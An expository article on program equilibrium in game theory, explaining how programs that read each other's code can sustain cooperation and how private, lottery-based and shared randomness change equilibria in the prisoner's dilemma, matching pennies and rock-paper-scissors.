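# Mixed strategies in programmed games: what randomness adds to cooperation between programs

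## What is a programmed game, and where can chance enter it?

In a programmed game, or program game, each player writes and submits a computer program that moves on their behalf. Each program receives the source code of the others as input and outputs a single move in an ordinary game, called the base game, which is played only once. The program game is the larger game in which the players choose what to submit. Program games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they use the fact from computer science that one program can read another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such games could model, among other things, smart contracts, mutually transparent institutions and AI agents with readable code.

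Program games are interesting mostly because two programs can stably cooperate in a base game where two people choosing for themselves would both have good reason not to. The simplest programs that do this are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same move when given the same texts as input. But game theory relies heavily on random moves, and once programs can randomize, it matters when they do so and who can see the outcome.

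### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice. A standard version has these payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a practical example. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own space private while using the other's.

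If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns Row one unit more whatever Column does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The game is symmetric, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, counts dominance as the strongest of three arguments for defecting. Another is caution: a defector is sure of at least 1, while a cooperator may end up with 0. The remaining one is stability, since mutual defection is the only pair of choices that neither player would regret having made, given the other's. (His payoffs are slightly different, with 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defector, but the arguments carry over unchanged.)

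### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

A player can also leave the choice of move to chance. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a mixed strategy as a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, with one number for each available move. Each number is the probability that the player makes that move. A pure strategy is the special case in which one move has probability one. Players compare mixed strategies by their expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all combinations of moves, weighted by the probability of each combination.

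In the prisoner's dilemma, let Row cooperate with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, and let the two draw independently. Row's expected payoff is then

3*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *p*)*q* + 1·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* + 3*q*.

So Row's own cooperation costs Row exactly *p*, and Column's cooperation brings Row 3*q*. Row can only control *p*, and the best value of *p* is zero whatever *q* may be. Randomness does not rescue cooperation in the base game. (Payoffs that split up in this way, into a sum of one term for each player's move, are additively separable. It is a special property, and many games lack it.)

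A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Nash observes that an equilibrium can never involve a dominated strategy, which rules out every mixture that includes cooperation. His main theorem is that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. He published his first proof in 1950, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, and the 1951 proof is simpler.

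That proof starts with any set of mixed strategies, one for each player. A move's gain is how much more it would earn than the player's present mixture, or zero if it would earn less. The proof adds each move's gain to its weight, then divides each player's weights by their new total so that they again add up to one. This rule is continuous and turns sets of mixed strategies into sets of mixed strategies. By a theorem of Brouwer's, a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one set unchanged.

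No player can improve on such a fixed point. Every mixture gives positive weight to at least one move that earns no more than the mixture's average, and that move's gain is zero. If another of the player's moves had a positive gain, the division would shrink the zero-gain move's weight. But the rule changes no weights at a fixed point, so every gain is zero and no player has a better move to switch to.

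Nash also gives a test for equilibrium that is easier to compute with than the definition. A set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every move that a player uses with positive probability earns the highest payoff available to that player, given what the others do. All the moves in a player's mixture must therefore earn the same payoff, which is called the indifference condition. If one move earned less, the player could do better by playing it less often.

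### Matching pennies

Matching pennies shows why a player would want to randomise, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the faces match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

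No pair of pure strategies is stable here, because the loser would rather have shown the other face. Neither player can use a single face in equilibrium, since the other would then settle on the winning reply. An equilibrium must still exist, and we can find it with the indifference condition. Let Column show heads with probability *q*. Row earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Row will use both faces only if these are equal, so *q* = ½. The same calculation for Column shows that Row's probability of heads, *p*, is also ½. The unique equilibrium is for each player to toss a fair coin.

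Row's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is zero for every *q* when *p* = ½. A Row player who tosses a fair coin therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows that Row is tossing a fair coin. Row would do worse if Column learned how the coin had landed before choosing.

Pure strategies give no such protection. If Row must pick a face and Column can respond to it, Row gets −1, and if Column must go first, Row gets 1. Going second is worth two units. For mixed strategies the advantage disappears, and this is true well beyond matching pennies. The minimax theorem, which goes back to von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, covers every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Writing *u*(*p*, *q*) for Row's expected payoff when Row uses the mixed strategy *p* and Column uses *q*, the theorem is that

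max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*).

The left side is the most Row can guarantee when Column replies as well as possible to Row's probabilities. The right side is the least Column can hold Row to when Row replies as well as possible to Column's probabilities. The common number is the value of the game, which is zero for matching pennies.

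Bluffing in card games works on this principle. Nash found a single equilibrium in a simplified three-player poker game with only high and low cards. In that equilibrium, if nobody has yet bet, the third player bets on a low card with probability 0.635. Even if the other two players know this probability, they cannot tell whether a given bet is a bluff.

### Programs that read each other

In the programmed version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players submit programs. Tennenholtz starts from von Neumann's observation, in his early work on computer design, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, which the same program or another one can read and compare with other files. This makes the following program possible.

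> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row alone submits any other program, its text differs from Column's, so Column's program defects. Row then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. The same is true for Column, so neither player can gain by changing only their own program. A set of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

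We can write a small part of the program game as its own table, using three programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and the one that compares texts.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Compare texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Always defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Compare texts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The program game adds a better equilibrium, but two copies of "always defect" are still an equilibrium. The dominance argument for defection no longer works because it compares two of Row's moves against one fixed move by Column, whereas in the program game, changing Row's program can change what Column's program does.

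Howard illustrates the advantage with an imaginary tournament in which every entrant plays every other once. The entrants are five copies of the program that always defects and five copies of the program that compares texts, which he calls MIRROR. With his payoffs, each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 13. With the payoffs used here, the scores would be 9 and 17, because a MIRROR gets 3 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors.

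Comparing texts is at least as good as anything else in this table, but it is not the best reply to every program one could write. Howard also imagines a program on a fast computer that works out what a slower program will play and then plays the same move. Against that opponent, a program that always cooperates gets 3, while the program that compares texts finds a text different from its own, defects, and gets 1.

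A program can check whether another program's text matches its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz makes this possible by giving his programming language a built-in name for the program that is running. Howard shows that this name is unnecessary. His program has two parts, a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. To test another program, it checks that the other's first part matches the quotation and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only a program with identical text passes both checks, and that text is finite. He prints a 37-line version in BASIC.

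Programmed games use programs because a game cannot let each player adopt any rule at all for responding to the other's rule, as Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. If there were *N* possible rules and two moves, there would be 2 to the power *N* ways of assigning a move to each opposing rule, and each would itself have to be one of the *N* rules. This is impossible because 2 to the power *N* is larger than *N*, even when *N* is infinite. Programs are finite texts, so the set of all programs is well defined, and each can take any other as input.

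He also contrasts two reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not a procedure, and when both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. A machine can, however, check the condition in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me."

A programmed game also needs a rule for programs that never finish. Howard notes that if two programs each try to run the other to see what it will do, they will go on forever, and he requires an answer within a fixed time. Later work on such simulation uses random stopping to avoid this problem. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always finish. Rubinstein gives each player a default move for when the machine produces no valid answer. The choice of rule matters because a default move can change which replies are possible, but any of these rules works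 for programs that only compare texts.

When programs compare texts, adding a few spaces to one copy makes the two versions defect against each other, even though they still work in exactly the same way. Howard saw this weakness and thought it was a genuine problem to find a way to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation. Cooper and colleagues regard the equilibria as extremely fragile for the same reason, which is why they study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts.

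A more philosophical objection is that two players with the same program are really one player, so no dilemma remains. Howard replies that a program could compare only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then recognise each other even if they differed in everything else, and he counts them as separate individuals, like human twins. One might also suspect that this is only the kind of cooperation found between relatives, who share genes and so share an interest. Howard answers that one can write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. The equilibrium argument requires each program to detect a change in how the other plays, but the two programs need not be alike.

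### Where the idea came from

Several people independently came up with the program that compares texts. Howard credits the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, in this case a player's complete method of deciding. Just before his 1988 article went to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had already established the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*.

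A decade later Rubinstein generalized the idea to a machine game, in which each player picks a machine that reads the description of the other's machine. He also stated which outcomes of a two-player base game such machines can sustain using only pure moves. An outcome is enforceable if each player has a punishing move that leaves the other no better off than in that outcome, however the other responds. Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game. Mutual cooperation is enforceable because it gives each player 3, while a player who faces defection gets at most 1. The outcome in which Row cooperates and Column defects is not enforceable, because Row gets 0 there and can always secure 1 by defecting.

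In 2004, Tennenholtz gave the concept its current name and proved a general theorem on the payoffs that programs can reach. The theorem extended the result to any number of players and brought chance into the theory by allowing mixed strategies.

### Three places for chance

In the base game, there is only one way to play a mixed strategy. It doesn't matter when the player randomizes, because the opponent doesn't see it happen. In a program game, randomness can enter in at least three places, which differ in what the opponent sees.

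**Private randomness.** The program itself can make a random draw while it runs. In Tennenholtz's notation the instruction DO(1, 0) means "cooperate for certain" and DO(0, 1) means "defect for certain", and nothing prevents a player from writing DO(0.7, 0.3). The programs fix the probabilities, and the players' draws then take place in parallel, as in an ordinary game played once. (A real computer stores only finitely many digits, so with *k* binary digits it can get a probability right only to within 2 to the power −*k*. He treats this as a technicality.)

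Cooper and colleagues model the same thing by putting the randomness in the program's input. The program is a fixed procedure, but one of its inputs is an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which only that program has and which is independent of the other programs' lists. To cooperate with probability 0.7, the program reads the first number and cooperates if it is below 0.7.

In both models, an opponent who reads the program's text can learn the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Running the program in advance would not reveal the result either, because the trial run would use different random numbers and so produce only one sample of what the program might do. The probabilities are easier to find in Tennenholtz's programs, where they appear as constants, than in a long program that uses random numbers at many points. In such a program, the probability of cooperation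 may take a lot of work to calculate, and someone who can only run the program has to estimate it from samples.

**Randomising over programs.** The player can instead draw a program by lottery beforehand and submit it. The other player, who is choosing a program at the same time, may know the odds but does not know the result. The other player's program, however, receives the text of the program that was drawn.

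Matching pennies shows how much the timing of a coin toss can matter. Suppose Row tosses a fair coin to decide whether to submit "always show heads" or "always show tails". Column submits a program that recognizes either text and shows the opposite face, so Row loses every time and gets −1. If Row instead submits a single program that tosses a fair coin as it runs, Row still shows heads half the time but breaks even on average against any program Column submits.

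Early theorists wrote little about lotteries over programs. Tennenholtz notes in a footnote that his theorem does not use mixtures of programs, and he leaves them for further study. Cooper and colleagues define the game so that players may randomise over programs, but they add that for most purposes it is enough to imagine each player submitting just one.

**Shared randomness.** Finally, all the programs can receive the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues call this a correlated program game, in which each program also gets a private sequence. An opponent's program receives the shared draw as input and can read the other program's text to work out how it will use that draw. A choice based only on the shared sequence is therefore not hidden from the opponent. If Row's program used that sequence to choose heads or tails in matching pennies, Column's program could work out Row's choice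 and show the opposite face.

What a shared coin can do is coordinate. Rubinstein uses a small game known as the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which:

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays *a* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays *b* | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two programs that read the same fair coin can both play *a* on heads and both play *b* on tails. They always match, and each player expects a payoff of 1.5. If each program tosses its own fair coin, they match only half the time, and each player expects 0.75. No other independent probabilities give both players 1.5. The payoffs add up to 3 only when the programs match, so both players can expect 1.5 only if the programs match every time. With independent draws, that happens only if both programs always make the same fixed choice, which gives one player 2 and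 the other 1.

Play is correlated when the players' moves may depend on each other, as they do with the shared coin. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish the feasible payoffs that independent draws can produce on average from those that any joint distribution over the moves can produce. The second set contains the first, and in the battle of the sexes it is strictly larger. The two sets are the same in the prisoner's dilemma above, where Row's expected payoff, 1 − *p* + 3*q*, depends on how often each player cooperates and not on whether they do so on the same occasions.

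Deterministic programs can already secure 3 for each player in the prisoner's dilemma, but matching pennies is harder for them. None of its four outcomes is enforceable in Rubinstein's sense. One player gets −1 in each outcome, and the winner cannot hold the loser to −1 by showing any single face, because the loser can always show the other. His result for pure moves therefore does not guarantee any equilibrium in this game, yet two programs that each toss a private fair coin are in equilibrium. Does private randomness, a lottery over programs or a shared random sequence also let programs reach outcomes in other games that deterministic programs cannot?

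## Which standard results on mixed strategies survive when programs can read each other?

The standard results on mixed strategies apply to players who cannot react to each other's choice of strategy. This condition always holds in a base game, because players don't see each other's probabilities before moving, but in a program game it holds only for programs that ignore what they read. Some of the results therefore fail for the moves that programs make, and others hold only if the programs can randomize privately and with the right probabilities.

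### Indifference and dominance

Suppose Row cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma and Column always cooperates. Row then expects 1 − ½ + 3 = 3.5 and Column expects 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so both do better than the 1 they get from mutual defection. These strategies are not an equilibrium of the base game. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so Row is not indifferent between the two moves in its mixture, and both players use a strictly dominated move.

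Yet both players can submit the following program.

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate with probability ½ if I am Row's program, and cooperate for certain if I am Column's. Otherwise, defect.

Both players can submit the same text because Tennenholtz's language lets a program look up which player submitted it. If the texts match, the players' expected payoffs are 3.5 and 1.5. If either player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1. The matching programs therefore form a program equilibrium, which is one case of Tennenholtz's general theorem on the payoffs that programs can reach.

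The indifference condition holds in the base game because the opponent can't see a change in probabilities. If Row cooperated with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, Column would keep cooperating and Row would gain 0.1. In the program game, the 0.5 is part of the text of Row's program. If Row writes 0.4 instead, Column's program finds a mismatch and defects, and Row's payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.

Column cooperates in the program equilibrium because Row's program would defect against any other text. Seeing Row's probabilities would not be enough. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) examines games in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower sees the probabilities before moving. Such a leader doesn't have to be indifferent either, but in the prisoner's dilemma the commitment would gain Row nothing, since Column's best reply is to defect whatever probability Row commits to.

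Both results are still true of the choice between programs. In any Nash equilibrium of the program game, a player who randomises over programs must expect the same payoff from every program in the lottery, and no player ever submits a strictly dominated program. The second condition rules out nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, however. For any program at all, one can write an opponent that cooperates with exactly that text and defects against every other. Against this opponent the chosen program earns at least 3 and all others earn at most 1. So no program is strictly dominated, including the one that always cooperates. (It does look dominated in the earlier table of three programs, but only because the table leaves out the opponents that would reward it.)

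### Drawing a plan in advance or drawing each move

In a game with several stages, a player can randomise by drawing a complete plan before the game starts or by making a separate draw at each move. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for any player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them. For every lottery over plans, some way of drawing move by move gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the opponents do, and vice versa.

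In matching pennies played twice, suppose Row chooses with equal probability between two plans, heads both times or tails both times. Row can get the same probabilities by tossing a coin in the first round and repeating that face in the second, but only if Row remembers the first round. A forgetful Row who tosses a coin each time would show heads twice with probability ¼ instead of ½.

In a program game, randomising over programs is the natural counterpart of drawing a plan in advance, and submitting one program that uses private randomness is the counterpart of drawing the move when it is due. The two are not equivalent. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob sends a robot, representing an AI agent, to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice. The winner gets 1 from the loser, and a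 tie is worth 0.

Bob could send Uniform-bot, which has an internal random number generator and plays each move with probability ⅓. Or he could draw one of three robots at random: Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, each of which can make only one move. Either way, he plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. Alice's average winnings depend on what she can find out about the robot that arrives:

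| | Alice knows only Bob's overall odds | Alice reads the robot's probabilities | Alice foresees the robot's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob sends Uniform-bot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob draws one of three fixed robots | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice can't inspect the robot, Bob's two methods are equivalent, as in Kuhn's theorem. They are too if she can predict the output of the internal generator, because she then wins every time. They differ only in the middle column, where she can read the program but not its random draw. That is the usual situation in a program game, and the lottery fails there, as it does in matching pennies, because the draw comes before Alice looks.

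The lottery doesn't always hurt Bob. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a Bob who sends Uniform-bot with probability 0.3 and Rock-bot with probability 0.7, so he plays rock with probability 0.3 × ⅓ + 0.7 = 0.8 overall. If he instead sent a single robot that played rock with probability 0.8 and the other moves with probability 0.1 each, Alice would play paper and win 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average. She also averages 0.7 against the lottery, because she wins 1 from Rock-bot and breaks even with Uniform-bot. Paper is a best reply to both robots, so she gains nothing by learning which one she faces. In a game like this one, where Alice's gain is Bob's loss, a lottery over programs hurts Bob only if no single reply is best against every program in it.

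Kuhn's theorem still holds when programs can read each other. Submitting a program is a move that the other program observes, and submitting Uniform-bot is a different move from submitting Rock-bot. Submitting Uniform-bot is therefore a different strategy from choosing at random among Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, even though both lead to rock, paper and scissors equally often.

### Does an equilibrium still exist?

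Nash's existence theorem covers games with finitely many strategies, so it doesn't apply directly to the program game, where there are infinitely many programs to choose from. But given any equilibrium of the base game, each player can submit a program that ignores the other programs and privately draws a move with that player's equilibrium probabilities. If one player switches to a different program, the others' moves keep the same probabilities. The new program can only produce some mixture of moves against them, and by the definition of equilibrium no mixture does better than the original one. Every equilibrium of the base game is therefore also a program equilibrium, provided that the programs can draw the required probabilities.

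Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a game in which only Alice can inspect the other side, and must pay a fee to do so. If Bob always sends the same randomising robot, she already knows its probabilities in equilibrium, so she has no reason to pay for an inspection. The result fails if inspection lets her foresee the robot's random choice. In rock-paper-scissors she would then pay any fee below 1 and win every time.

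Private draws are essential to this. Suppose instead that the programs in matching pennies are deterministic and the players may only randomise over programs. For simplicity, suppose also that a program can compare the other's text with its own or with texts stored inside it, and then show a face, but cannot run the other program. Whatever finite lottery Row uses, Column can write a program that stores the full text of each of Row's programs. Column's program is then longer than any of Row's, so none of them can contain it. Each of Row's programs shows a fixed face to any text it doesn't recognise, so Column's program can look up that face and show the opposite. Column therefore wins every time.

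If Row's lottery covers infinitely many programs, finitely many of them still account for 99% of the probability, and Column can expect at least 0.98 by storing those programs. Row can do the same against any lottery Column uses. In an equilibrium, each player would therefore have to expect at least 0.98, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to zero. So this program game has no equilibrium, even though each player may use any lottery over programs. The game does have an equilibrium if the rules limit the length of the programs, because there are then only finitely many and Nash's theorem applies. It also has one if the programs may toss private coins, because the fair-coin equilibrium is then available.

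### Can a program draw exactly the right probability?

Computers commonly make random choices using random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program that uses at most *k* bits assigns a move to each of the 2ᵏ equally likely strings, so each move's probability is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. One bit is enough for matching pennies, but rock-paper-scissors requires probabilities of ⅓, which no fixed number of bits can produce exactly because no power of two is divisible by three. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, point out that a program that stops within *T* steps can read at most *T* bits, so no program with a time limit can produce an exact ⅓.

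The error is small, but an opponent can exploit it. Eight bits give 256 strings, and the most even split is 86 for rock and 85 each for paper and scissors. An opponent who reads this program plays paper and wins 1/256 on average. In general, the best program with *k* bits loses 1/2ᵏ on average to an opponent who plays the best reply.

Without a time limit, a program can play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly ⅓ each. In the standard method, which Halpern and Pass describe, the program tosses a coin twice and plays rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails, it starts again. Each move has probability ¼ in every round, so the three are equally likely whenever the program stops. The probability that it is still running after *n* rounds is 1/4ⁿ, so it stops with probability one, and it needs only 2⅔ tosses on average. But no fixed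 number of tosses guarantees that it will stop. Howard's requirement of an answer within a fixed time therefore excludes this program, as does a language without loops.

Thirds are not the worst case. If the payoffs are rational numbers, two players can always make do with rational probabilities, as Orzech and Rinard (2025) note in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*. With two players, each indifference condition involves only the other player's probabilities and is linear in them. With three players, the conditions contain products of two players' probabilities, and the solutions can be irrational. Orzech and Rinard give a three-player game with two moves each and payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the probabilities with which the players make their first move, the three indifference conditions are

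2*x*₂ − *x*₂*x*₃ = 1,  *x*₁ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ = 1,  3*x*₁*x*₂ = 1.

Eliminating *x*₁ and *x*₂ leaves *x*₃² + 3*x*₃ − 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is *x*₃ = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303, and the other two probabilities are about 0.566 and 0.589. Orzech and Rinard check case by case that the game has no equilibrium in which some player makes a move for certain, so this equilibrium is the only one. (The 0.635 in Nash's three-player poker game is also a rounded irrational number.) For every number of players from four up, Orzech and Rinard construct a game whose only equilibrium has probabilities that no formula with roots can express.

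A program can still make a move with exactly such a probability. Halpern and Pass give a procedure that works for any computable number, meaning one that a program can calculate to as many digits as required. To make a move with probability *x*₃, about 0.303, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and compares it with the binary digits of *x*₃, which begin 0.0100110. It stops at the first digit where the two differ and makes the move if the random number is smaller. Since each random digit has an even chance of differing, the program needs only two coin tosses on average, as it would for almost any probability. The extra work is in computing the digits of *x*₃, which for the five-player game of Orzech and Rinard means finding roots of polynomials of degree 26 with ten-digit coefficients.

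This procedure requires computable equilibrium probabilities, and Halpern and Pass show that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium that meets this requirement. The conditions for an equilibrium are a finite list of polynomial inequalities. Nash's theorem guarantees that they have a solution in the real numbers, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that they then also have one in the computable numbers. So programs with no time limit can reproduce at least one equilibrium of every such base game exactly, and programs with a time limit can come as close as their random bits allow.

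### When randomising costs something

All of this assumes that randomising does not lower a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass drop that assumption in a model that first appeared in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), an earlier version of their paper. Each player picks a machine to play the base game, and payoffs depend on both the moves and the amount of computation. The machines do not read each other. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a machine that always makes the same move reduces its owner's payoff by 1, and a machine that randomises reduces it by 2. The game has no equilibrium, even though the players can randomise.

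To see why, suppose that two machines are in equilibrium and Row's machine randomises. Row's expected winnings are an average of what rock, paper and scissors would each win against Column's machine, so at least one of these moves wins at least the average. A machine that always plays that move wins no less and costs 1 less, so Row would switch to it. Row's machine therefore cannot randomise, and by the same argument neither can Column's. That leaves pairs of fixed moves, and none of these is in equilibrium either. If the moves tie, either player can gain 1 by switching to the move that beats the other player's. If they don't tie, the loser can gain 2 the same way.

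Halpern and Pass word the first step slightly differently, with Row switching to the move that beats Column's likeliest move. That is enough when the costs are 1 and 2, but they add that any extra cost of randomising will do. If the extra cost is very small, Row has to pick the best fixed reply, which may be a different move. For example, if Column plays rock with probability 0.4, scissors with 0.35 and paper with 0.25, then paper beats the likeliest move and wins 0.05 on average, while rock wins 0.10.

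The indifference condition makes mixed equilibria fragile. A mixture never earns more than the best move in it, so even the smallest penalty for randomising makes that move better than the mixture. But if randomising reduces a player's payoff by *c* and both players randomise uniformly, neither can gain more than *c* by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this an ε-equilibrium, with ε equal to *c*. When *c* is tiny, one could reasonably expect the players to keep randomising.

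An indirect charge has the same effect. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later steps are not. A machine that might run past the limit has a positive expected cost, and its owner would do better with the best fixed move, which is free. In an equilibrium, then, both machines must stop within 10,000 steps, so they cannot draw an exact ⅓. But rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium other than exact thirds, so again the game has none. This failure is negligible in practice. If a machine repeats the double toss until it has made 10,000 tosses and plays rock if it still has no result, the best reply wins only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on average. (This supposes that the free steps leave time for all the tosses.)

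Penalties for slow computation can also favour randomising. Halpern and Pass imagine a player who must say whether a large number is prime and is heavily penalised for computing slowly. A randomised test might give a reliable answer in time when every deterministic test is too slow. The player then strictly prefers the randomising machine to any deterministic one, which never happens with mixed strategies in an ordinary game.

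Their main existence theorem requires randomisation to be free but allows other computation to be costly. Players choose from finitely many deterministic machines, or from machines that first draw one of these at random and then run it. A machine that randomises must cost no more than the machine it draws. Any private information must take finitely many forms, and the payoffs and probabilities must be computable. The proof treats each deterministic machine as a move in a finite game, with its computing costs included in the payoffs. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in lotteries over machines, and the digit-by-digit procedure turns each lottery into a single machine.

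That last step is harmless in their model because the machines cannot read each other. In a program game, it would replace a lottery over Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot with Uniform-bot, and an opponent who can read the robots would treat the lottery quite differently from Uniform-bot.

The argument against an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors has a similar gap when programs can read each other, since it assumes that Column's machine carries on as before when Row switches. Let both players submit a program that plays rock if the texts match and otherwise plays each move with probability exactly ⅓. Suppose that the penalty for randomising applies only when a program actually draws, which the model of Halpern and Pass allows because penalties may depend on the input. When the texts match, the programs tie without drawing, and each player gets 0 − 1 = −1 after the minimum penalty of 1.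 A player who submits anything else faces a uniform draw, so they win 0 on average and still incur a penalty of at least 1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is a program equilibrium. The players avoid the penalty for randomising because their programs draw only if the texts differ. The equilibrium requires that comparing texts carry no penalty. If there were even a slight one, a player would do better to submit a program that plays rock without comparing.

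## Which payoffs can programs reach if each draws its own random move?

Programs with private randomness can reach payoffs that no equilibrium of the base game produces, such as 3.5 for one player and 1.5 for the other in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that, for any base game with finitely many players and moves, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if they are the expected payoffs when each player independently draws a move from some mixed strategy. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could secure while all the others tried to punish them.

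Game theorists call a result like this a folk theorem. In the original folk theorem, patient players repeat the same game many times and keep to an agreement because the others would punish a breach in later rounds. A program game is played only once, but the other programs can read a deviating player's text before they move, so they punish the deviation in that same play.

The theorem uses only private randomness. Fortnow (2008) points out in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that each player must choose one program without randomising, but the program can randomise.

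### The threat point

Suppose that all the other players try to keep player *i*'s payoff as low as possible, and that *i* knows the probabilities they use. The payoff that *i* can still get is *i*'s threat point:

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of max over *s* of *u*ᵢ(*s*, *s*₋ᵢ).

Here *s*₋ᵢ is a list of mixed strategies, one for each of the other players, who draw their moves independently, *s* is one of *i*'s own moves, and *u*ᵢ is *i*'s expected payoff. The maximum is *i*'s expected payoff from the best reply to the punishers' probabilities. As before, a mixture could do no better than the best single move. The punishers choose their probabilities to make this maximum as small as they can.

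In the prisoner's dilemma, a punisher who cooperates with probability *q* lets the other player earn 1 + 3*q* by defecting. This is lowest when *q* = 0, so each player's threat point is 1. In matching pennies, each player can hold the other to 0 by tossing a fair coin, so both threat points are 0. Its payoffs always add up to zero, so 0 for each player is the only individually rational pair and, by the theorem, the only pair that programs can reach in equilibrium.

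### A program with a target

Tennenholtz proves his theorem by writing a single program for all the players to submit. The program's target is a list of mixed strategies with individually rational payoffs. The program first fills in a table of *n*² mixed strategies, where *n* is the number of players. The table holds each player's target strategy and, for every two different players *i* and *j*, the strategy that *j* uses to help hold *i* to *v*ᵢ. The program then continues as follows.

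> Go through the players in order. If a player's text differs from mine, draw my move from my punishment strategy against that player and stop. If all the texts are identical to mine, draw my move from my target strategy.

Each program looks up which player submitted it and uses that player's part of the table. For the payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5, the table has four entries. Row's target is to cooperate with probability ½, Column's target is to cooperate with probability 1, and each player punishes the other by defecting. With ten players, the table would have a hundred entries, ninety of them punishments.

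A player might also submit a text that is not a valid program. Tennenholtz removes any incentive to do this by giving such a player a payoff lower than any in the base game. Validity is easy to check in his loop-free language, because one only has to confirm that every branch ends in a move.

### Why programs can reach these payoffs and no others

If every player submits this program, all the texts match, everyone draws from their target strategy, and the expected payoffs are the target payoffs. If player *i* alone submits a different program, every other program detects the mismatch and draws its move from its punishment strategy against *i*. These strategies are the same whatever *i* submits. Player *i*'s program can read the punishers' probabilities but not the results of their draws, and the best reply to those probabilities earns *v*ᵢ. The target already gives *i* at least that much,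 so *i* cannot gain by deviating.

This argument covers deviations by one player at a time, as the definition of equilibrium requires. If two players change their programs together, the remaining programs punish only the one who comes first in the order. So with three or more players, two of them might gain by deviating jointly.

Tennenholtz's written proof stops there, but the theorem also excludes all other payoffs. This half follows from the limits of his programming language. Every program outputs a mixed strategy, and the draws are independent, so the payoffs are feasible by definition.

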